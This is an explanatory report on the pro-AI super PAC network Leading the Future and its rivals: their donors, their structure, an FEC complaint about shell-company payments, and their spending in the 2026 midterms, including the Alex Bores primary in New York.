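# Leading the Future: the pro-AI super PAC network and its election strategy

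## What is Leading the Future, and who pays for it and runs it?

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that spends on elections on behalf of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. AI investors and executives launched it in August 2025, and its first large test is the November 2026 midterm elections. It supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation of AI and opposes some who want more. It mainly wants a single federal AI law that would override differing state laws (federal preemption). Nearly all the money it has disclosed came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna.

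The network combines two kinds of legal body. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mostly makes independent expenditures, which urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. It must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by a watchdog group that wants to end unlimited spending, traces the growth of such spending to *Citizens United v. FEC*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision.

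A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some political work without publicly naming its donors. The Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026) explained that such a nonprofit can run adverts praising or attacking a candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report the total it raised in a yearly return to the tax authorities.

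### What the network wants

The founders made their case in a launch statement, which the business news site Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). They wrote that hundreds of millions of consumers already use AI services every week and that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into the infrastructure. They argued that rules that unduly constrain or delay development would therefore mean less growth and fewer jobs for the country. They also promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and the politicians who support them.

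That statement offers only a "clear, high-level policy agenda" and does not mention preemption. The network's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, were more direct with *The Wall Street Journal*, saying they were up against a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). By January 2026, the super PAC was promising to help candidates of either party who would pass a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS called the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

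Whether that is fair depends on what the federal law would contain. A company that must comply with fifty states' laws has a real complaint, but a strict national law would resolve it as well as a lax one. Congress had no national law ready to replace the states' laws. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that included no federal rules to take its place. The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it.

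### The Fairshake model

The method came from the cryptocurrency industry, as Moore (2025) pointed out in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* in the week of the launch. Fairshake, crypto's super PAC network, had been one of the big spenders of the 2024 elections. The overlap in people is considerable. Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to Fairshake and similar crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), a briefing from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

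The strategy starts with raising a very large fund early and publicly, so that politicians know about it well before any vote. Fairshake had $141 million by October 2025, more than it and its two affiliates spent in the 2024 election.

The committee then supports friendly candidates in both parties, so the industry has allies whichever party controls Congress. In 2024, the crypto industry spent $10 million each to support the Democratic Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and $40 million to support Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio.

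The strategy also includes spending against a few opponents. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, and she lost to Adam Schiff. Moreno's opponent in Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a sitting Democratic senator and crypto sceptic, also lost. Such campaigns are aimed mainly at the rest of Congress. A member who has seen $10 million spent against a colleague may decide that a vote on crypto regulation isn't worth the risk, even if the industry spends nothing on that member. It is much less certain how far the money caused either defeat, since Schiff had far more money than Porter to begin with and Donald Trump carried Ohio comfortably on the day Brown lost. But the spending can deter politicians as long as they believe it caused the defeats.

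The network's adverts can be about subjects other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One advert from the network told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, where the network was supporting the Republican Chris Gober, an advert called him a "MAGA warrior". These contrasting messages make sense if the network's aim is to help candidates win and have their gratitude afterwards. AI would have been an awkward subject, since a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

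### Committees and leaders

Donors mostly give to the lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, which passes money to the committees that buy the advertising. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. American Mission registered in August 2025 and Think Big that October, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. A Democratic primary voter who looks up an advert's sponsor therefore finds a committee that backs Democrats, though the same donors also pay for the Republican adverts.

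The lead PAC's transfers to the rest of the network are public. NOTUS found that in 2025 it sent $5 million each to two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4). In the first three months of 2026, it sent each super PAC another $5 million and gave $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Build American AI runs issue campaigns under its executive director, Nathan Leamer. In 2025, it and the lead PAC ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption.

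A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, was set up to help candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026. It had reported no donations up to 30 September but then spent $400,000 on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, concluded that it must have raised money after that date. Committees had until 3 December, a month after the vote, to file their post-election reports (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

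Moffatt and Vlasto run the network together. Moffatt is a Republican digital strategist who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto is a Democrat who was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and later chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York.

Vlasto's past caused trouble with the White House, even though the network's views on regulation were close to those of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. The founders also had not consulted the administration before the launch, and officials disliked the prospect of industry money helping Democrats win back seats. One official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would "not have the blessing of the president or his team", and advised donors to think twice. By April 2026 Sacks was backing a separate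 nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

### How much money, and whose

Published totals for the network differ by a factor of nearly two, mainly because they count different things.

| Date | Total | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $100 million | whole network, "committed" | launch statement |
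| January 2026 | $125 million | whole network, second half of 2025 | network's announcement, via NOTUS |
| January 2026 | $50.3 million | lead PAC only, to 31 December 2025 | FEC filing, via NOTUS |
| April 2026 | over $140 million | whole network to date | network's announcement, via Axios |
| Autumn 2026 | $75.1 million | lead PAC only, whole cycle | FEC filings, via Citation Needed |

The last figure comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a live tracker of election spending. The tracker also gives a combined total of $80.8 million for the federal committees, but this seems to double-count the $5 million that the lead PAC passed to Think Big in 2025. Counting that money once, outside donors gave the federal super PACs a little under $76 million.

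Part of the gap is money that isn't reported to the FEC. Build American AI can take donations without naming the donors, and committees working in state elections report to the states. The network said it began 2026 with $70 million in cash, while Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the balance in the federal filings at $49.6 million, which leaves about $20 million outside those filings.

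Unpaid pledges probably explain much of the rest. In October 2025 Massoglia listed a $50 million pledge from Andreessen and Horowitz and another from the Brockmans, which together make up the $100 million "committed" at the launch. Each pair had paid half by the end of December, so $50 million was still outstanding when the network announced that it had raised $125 million. That total was about $74 million more than its federal committees had reported receiving from outside donors.

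The April announcement fits this reading. The lead PAC took in $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but the announced total rose by only about $15 million. If the earlier $125 million had all been cash, the new total would have been at least $150 million. The network had apparently counted some donations when donors pledged them. This is an inference from round numbers, and the nonprofit's books, which could confirm it, are private.

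The donations to the federal committees are much clearer. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Together, the four gave $75 million, about 99% of what the federal committees took in from outside. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway, a major Democratic donor, came to regret his donation, according to Hashim and Irwin.

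The Brockmans' second $25 million donation did not arrive. Leading the Future had told *The New York Times* in February 2026 to expect it in the first quarter, but neither that quarter's filing nor the next one included it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, citing the *Times*). In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff on Slack that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. The message stayed private until the end of September. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes the retreat to "intense backlash", and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace it to pressure from the company's own staff. The lead PAC then reported no new donations for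 the third quarter, though the network still had more than $20 million.

### OpenAI's part

OpenAI's employees were angry because they suspected that Leading the Future was in some sense the company's own project. OpenAI responded on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". In May, a spokesperson had already told *Wired*, as quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with the super PAC or with Build American AI.

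OpenAI acknowledges that the network's founders consulted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, while setting it up, but says he has no involvement now. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto as co-leader, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

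Transformer also had text messages from Leamer, the head of Build American AI. On 3 May he wrote that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose organisation funds his. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

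Most of these statements can be true at once. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. The Brockmans' money could also have reached Build American AI through the lead PAC, which sent the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, when the couple supplied about half of the PAC's funds. Outsiders cannot check the denial of a direct corporate gift because the nonprofit's donor list is secret. Still, Leamer was in a position to know how people inside the network talked about their funders, and he did not describe Brockman's gift as a private matter.

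The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group hostile to the network, calls it Lehane's "brainchild". The public evidence supports only that he gave advice at the start and perhaps chose one of the leaders. The Revolving Door Project sees a contradiction between OpenAI's June statement and *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on Lehane. But both could be true if his role ended with the founding, because OpenAI's statement was in the present tense and did not mention the founding.

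Another clue is that the network's positions changed when OpenAI's did. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 too, after it passed. Leading the Future then came out in support of New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI models, after spending millions against the act's co-author, Alex Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both measures, so the network was not simply following Andreessen Horowitz, its largest funder. It may have been following OpenAI, or it may have noticed, as OpenAI had, that fighting these laws was becoming unpopular.

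The two were further apart on tactics, at least in public. Lehane told one outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", and the June statement condemned astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

### The complaint about hidden payments

The rules on super PACs cover where the money goes as well as where it comes from. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against two of the network's committees, Think Big and American Mission. The complaint, summarised in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), accuses both of paying their suppliers through shell companies so that the public cannot see who the suppliers are.

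Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big paid more than $6.4 million to Lantern Production Consultants, 96.8% of its reported payments. American Mission paid more than $4.1 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, 94.4% of its payments. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on adverts, and both seem to exist only on paper. Yet each had supposedly provided a wide range of campaign services. The Campaign Legal Center argues that established firms must have done the work as subcontractors, and that federal law requires a committee to name its subcontractors when it pays them through a shell company.

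The group can only guess at the motive. Consultants may want to hide their work for opponents of AI regulation. American political consultants also tend to serve one party, and their other clients might object to their working for a network that funds both. The legal claim depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real suppliers, not on either guess. The same-day formation and the near-total share of payments make the suspicion reasonable, but they don't establish who did the work.

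The practice seems to have grown after the complaint. More than $30 million had passed through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge's Intercept investigation of the network's filings.

Enforcement was in doubt from the start. According to Massoglia, in October 2025 the FEC had only two of its six seats filled and had lacked a quorum, which it needs to penalise anyone, since that May. On 29 October 2026, almost six months after the filing, the accusation was still unproven, and Leading the Future had not responded to The Intercept's request for comment.

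## Who organised against it, and with what money?

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded it a few months after Leading the Future launched. Other groups later joined the opposition, including the Guardrails Alliance, which has OpenAI employees among its donors.

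Together these groups outspent the industry's side. According to Gage, super PACs that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million by 6 November 2026, three days after the midterms, and pro-industry ones had spent $27.9 million. It is less clear when they took the lead. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, shows Leading the Future ahead on 22 June by $26.3 million to $18.9 million, but it appears to count only Public First on the other side.

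### How the two networks compare

Public First has almost the same structure as Leading the Future. According to Citation Needed, Carson runs Public First's Democratic super PAC and Stewart runs its Republican one. Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Public First's policy priorities appear in Anthropic's February 2026 announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

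| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt (R), Josh Vlasto (D) | Brad Carson (D), Chris Stewart (R) |
| Main source of election money | named donors to the lead super PAC | the nonprofit, which need not name its donors |
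| State AI laws | a federal law should override them | they should stand unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
| National rules | light and uniform | openness about how leading developers manage risk; targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| China | oppose policies that help China overtake the US | export controls on AI chips |

Both networks want a federal AI law, but Leading the Future would give up state laws in exchange for a light one, while Public First would keep them until Congress passed something stronger. Under Public First's approach, the strictest state rules would in effect set the minimum for any deal. They differ less on other subjects. Both support protecting children online, and both ended up supporting New York's RAISE Act.

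### Anthropic's gifts and their conditions

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million on 21 July. If the $80 million was all cash, the nonprofit had received at least $100 million by 21 July. That is more than Leading the Future's federal committees ever reported, but less than the $140 million Leading the Future's network announced in April. The $80 million and $140 million are the groups' own figures, which outsiders cannot check.

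Many people at first assumed Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was campaign money. Reuters reported in February that the company would spend $20 million to back candidates who support regulating AI. In its announcement that day, Anthropic described the gift as support for public education and AI safeguards. It mentioned no restriction on using the money for elections, and said Public First Action would work with politicians who shared its priorities.

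Transformer reported the restriction that spring in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. It had asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted the money from being used to influence federal elections. The question suggests a legal motive, but the spokesperson gave no reason for the restriction.

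Anthropic (2026) described a wider restriction when it announced its second gift in July. It wrote that both gifts, $40 million in total, were only for public education and policy work and could not go towards electing or defeating a candidate at any level of government. Public First Action can still use the money for adverts about AI policy, and these can come close to campaigning. One of the group's adverts praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked voters to call and urge him to stand firm on safeguards. It didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

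The money can also help election spending indirectly. A 501(c)(4)'s primary activity cannot be political, which lawyers usually take to mean that political spending must stay below half of the group's total. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's full $40 million on education, it could therefore lawfully spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns.

### The other donors

Anthropic's condition covers the company's gifts but not those of its staff. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to the lead super PAC, Public First. Four colleagues, Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph, gave about $2.15 million between them, according to the federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The five supplied almost two thirds of the $4.91 million Public First had raised by 30 September. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000,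 and Michael Cohen of the University of California gave $500,000.

Public First reported no independent expenditures, but it gave $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy, which spent heavily on elections. Personal money from Anthropic's leaders and researchers therefore reached campaigns.

Most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy is harder to trace. Transformer's tracker shows that the committee had raised $20.74 million by 30 September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action. Nearly $10 million of it arrived between April and June, the quarter of the New York primary, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Under Anthropic's restriction, this money should have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not name. Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

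Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First for hiding much of its funding behind a nonprofit, an awkward arrangement for a group that asks AI companies to be more open. The article acknowledged that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors, but pointed out that it is not the network's main tool for influencing elections. Voters can therefore find out who paid for most of Leading the Future's campaign adverts, but not for most of Public First's.

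### The Guardrails Alliance and smaller groups

The Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Democratic organisers founded it, and its backers include the American Federation of Teachers. By October its super PAC and nonprofit had raised a combined $11.7 million, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

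WIRED found that seven current OpenAI employees had given the super PAC more than $215,000 by mid-July. Fearn (2026) summarised the report for the business magazine Inc. in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The sum is small beside the Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future. It was also concentrated, with the San Francisco news site Mission Local attributing $205,000 to two OpenAI workers. One donor, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, told WIRED he feared that years of work on AI's potential harms would be wasted without rules to hold companies accountable.

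Public First tries to win allies in both parties, while Guardrails tries to make AI industry money a liability for any candidate who takes it. Guardrails spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary. She lost, as did Guardrails' four other general-election targets. One of them, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, and some Democrats complained that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

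Another group, Tomorrow Together, is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Its six targets all lost too. Gage counts "11 for 11" for the two groups, but Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, is on both lists, so they beat ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and that swing could explain every defeat except Gomez's. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

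Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funded the group You Can Push Back, which spent $977,000 supporting the Democrat Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary. Dream NYC, a committee with donors at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, supported Bores in New York.

### Public First's races outside New York

Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.49 million by 1 December. Defending Our Values had spent $7.4 million, according to Citation Needed. The two groups spent at least half of their combined total on Bores. The table gives the largest sums reported for other candidates in November's closer races. Its figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

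| Candidate | Race | Public First's spending | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 in his primary | lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida, 25th District | $857,000 | lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against his opponent, Gabe Evans | won |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | about $270,000, for his primary | won |

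Three more of the Democrats it backed won: Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Two more of its Republicans, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, lost in Texas. In total, all four of its Democrats and one of its five Republicans won. This split follows the national swing so closely that it is little evidence of whether the money affected the results.

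The effect of Public First's spending is not much easier to judge from individual races. In Nebraska, the crypto industry's Fairshake network spent $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent in the general election, about fifty times what Public First had spent on Ricketts. In Florida, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one, but Leading the Future's candidate, the sitting Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won by five points. Marques did win the nomination with Public First's backing, but he then lost in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

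A list of November results also omits candidates who had already lost primaries, including Bores, on whom the network spent the most. Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future did suffer losses, but most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost.

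### Is this just the other half of the industry?

Critics suspect that Anthropic is using Public First to get rules that suit its business, and some of the rules it wants would do so. In its July announcement, the company called for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Both would hold back Chinese competitors. Safety testing and reporting duties would also cost less for a company that already does the work than for a rival that would have to start doing it.

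Other proposals from Anthropic weaken the suspicion. It wants transparency duties to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would cover Anthropic and spare small start-ups. It also wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. That power could stop Anthropic's own products, so a company concerned only with commercial advantage would have little reason to ask for it.

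It is unclear how much Public First depends on Anthropic. Citation Needed describes the company as the network's chief funder, but on the June figures Anthropic's corporate gifts made up only a quarter of the nonprofit's money, and even after July they were probably no more than 40%. The rest could have come from hundreds of unconnected people or largely from Anthropic's shareholders and staff, and only the nonprofit's donor list could show which.

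A related worry is that voters will see two factions of one industry and trust neither. Journalists often described the contest as a fight between such factions. Fortune (2026) described the New York primary as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI, and White wrote that the industry was split on how it wanted to be regulated. There is less evidence about what voters thought. Guardrails, with its unions and rank-and-file workers, is harder to describe as a company's project, although it also takes money from people whose living depends on AI.

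Public First's defenders reply that without opposition, Leading the Future's money would have decided the matter. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and has supported candidates of both parties, told Curi that he began giving after watching Leading the Future raise money and choose candidates. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when, he thought, crypto money had too much influence over what candidates said about regulation. Other donors gave similar reasons.

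The argument is strong because Fairshake relies on the fear of attack adverts, and that threat is weaker if someone else has promised to pay for a defence. The promise can work before anyone spends much. Transformer argued that Public First had benefited in this way from the mistaken belief that it had campaign money from Anthropic, which made it look like a credible counterweight. Once the restriction became known, Transformer wondered whether the group was a "paper tiger". Jobs and Democracy spent millions in the following months, which settled that doubt.

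Someone needed to oppose Leading the Future, but Public First didn't have to have an AI company as its largest known donor or get most of its election money from people the public can't identify. Carson has argued that his side can manage with less money because the public already agrees with it. He told NOTUS that AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on", so an industry can't count on a complacent public. If he is right, Public First could afford to turn away donors who won't be named.

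## Why did it target Alex Bores, and what happened?

Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act and wanted similar rules from Congress. Its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent about $8.2 million against him in the primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. On 23 June 2026 he lost by 4,303 votes to Micah Lasher, who also supported the RAISE Act.

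Bores is a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, and he has represented part of the Upper East Side in the state assembly since 2023. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, partly on federal government projects. He says he left because the company renewed its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which Bores disputed.

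### What the RAISE Act requires

Bores introduced the bill in the assembly in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state senate. The legislature passed it that June. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modelled on a California law. She signed it on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

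Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that develop "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a detailed account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to safety incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

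A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Agreed version |
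|---|---|---|
| Large developers | more than $100 million spent on computing | more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | no such ban |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The largest loss was the ban on release, which could have kept a product off the market. The agreed version mostly requires disclosure. For the companies it covers, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators kept some provisions that go beyond California's, including the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) and a new state office to oversee compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported the result.

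### The objection to Bores

The network named Bores as its target on 17 November 2025, while the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the network said it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It had opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker one, but continued to describe Bores's views as extreme.

The network's argument that Congress should write the rules is a poor reason to oppose Bores, because he was trying to move from the state legislature to Congress. The disagreement must have been over what a federal law would contain, and Bores was promising to pursue the same kinds of regulation in Washington.

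Even that doesn't explain why the network attacked Bores but not Lasher. Bores was the bill's author and had made AI a large part of his campaign, so his defeat would be a clearer warning to other politicians, much as Katie Porter's defeat had warned them about opposing the crypto industry.

Bores embraced the role, saying in a statement that the race set "one ideology versus another" and that the choice was whether to regulate the powerful. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the result would show every other politician whether anyone could keep AI in check.

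### The campaign

Bores had entered the race in October 2025, after Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, announced his retirement. The network pledged at least $10 million to stop Bores. Within days of the November announcement, Bores told Wired that he thought the attack had backfired.

The network's opposition helped Bores raise money. By February, only 12% of his donations had come from the district. When the New York politics magazine City & State (2026) asked why, his spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he was raising money wherever he could to fight back because "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him. His campaign had raised $3.7 million by 3 June, more than Lasher's $2.6 million but much less than the $6.6 million raised by George Conway, a former Republican activist running on a promise to impeach Trump.

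Think Big's adverts attacked Bores over Palantir's work for ICE. This was shrewd in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where deportations were likely to anger more voters than an AI safety law would. It was also awkward for the network, because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of its donors, and Bores could reply that he had quit Palantir over its ICE contract. Federal filings list an advert's cost and the candidate it opposes but not its script, so they can't show how much of the money went on Palantir and how much on AI.

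The network also accused Bores of being beholden to a rival company. Vlasto, the network's co-leader, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds had set out to buy Bores a seat in Congress. Several of Bores's opponents repeated the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". When the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen began funding adverts for Bores, opponents also said that Bores would be friendly to crypto.

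Much of the money they complained about had arrived because of the attack. Larsen said his decision "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who want regulation. He also told *The New York Times* that Think Big's adverts disgusted him. But each new donor also made it easier to portray Bores as someone else's candidate.

Think Big had spent more than $2.4 million attacking Bores by 9 April, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). It therefore spent roughly 70% of its final $8.2 million in the last eleven weeks of the race.

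### What each side spent

The attack on Bores prompted others to spend more than twice as much supporting him as was spent on the attack. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the spending in his support at $19 million. Most of it came from Public First's Democratic super PAC, and the rest from Larsen's group, Dream NYC and others. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put about $10 million into Stand for New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher, who once worked for him.

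Most accounts of the race leave out Nuestro PAC, which says it represents Latino interests. It had spent more than $3 million against Lasher by 19 June, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). One of its funders had recently received a large donation from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The article suggests that Nuestro may therefore be another participant in the fight over AI, but there is no direct evidence of that.

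The table divides each sum by the 107,890 votes cast in the primary.

| Spending | Amount | Per vote cast |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores (Think Big) | $8.2 million | $76 |
| For Bores (all groups) | about $19 million | $176 |
| For Lasher (Stand for New York) | about $10 million | $93 |
| Against Lasher (Nuestro PAC) | over $3 million | $28 |

The groups supporting Bores spent about $505 per vote he received, and Bloomberg spent about $238 per vote Lasher received. If attacks on one front-runner count as help for the other, outside groups spent roughly $22 million helping Bores and $18 million helping Lasher. These totals are rough because some of the attacks will have helped Schlossberg or Conway instead.

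Published totals vary partly because the spending rose so quickly. In the week before the vote, Newsday reported $7.6 million spent against Bores, while the full-cycle filings compiled by Citation Needed show $8.2 million.

The totals also cover different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts spending for Bores at about $13 million, which is Public First's share alone. The local paper West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) gives $27 million as the total for all super PACs, but the groups for and against Bores together spent about that much, so the figure seems to omit Bloomberg's $10 million.

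Some headlines had Anthropic and OpenAI spending the $27 million. People connected to both companies did contribute, but the companies themselves deny funding campaigns.

The advertising tracker AdImpact ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

### Did the attack beat him?

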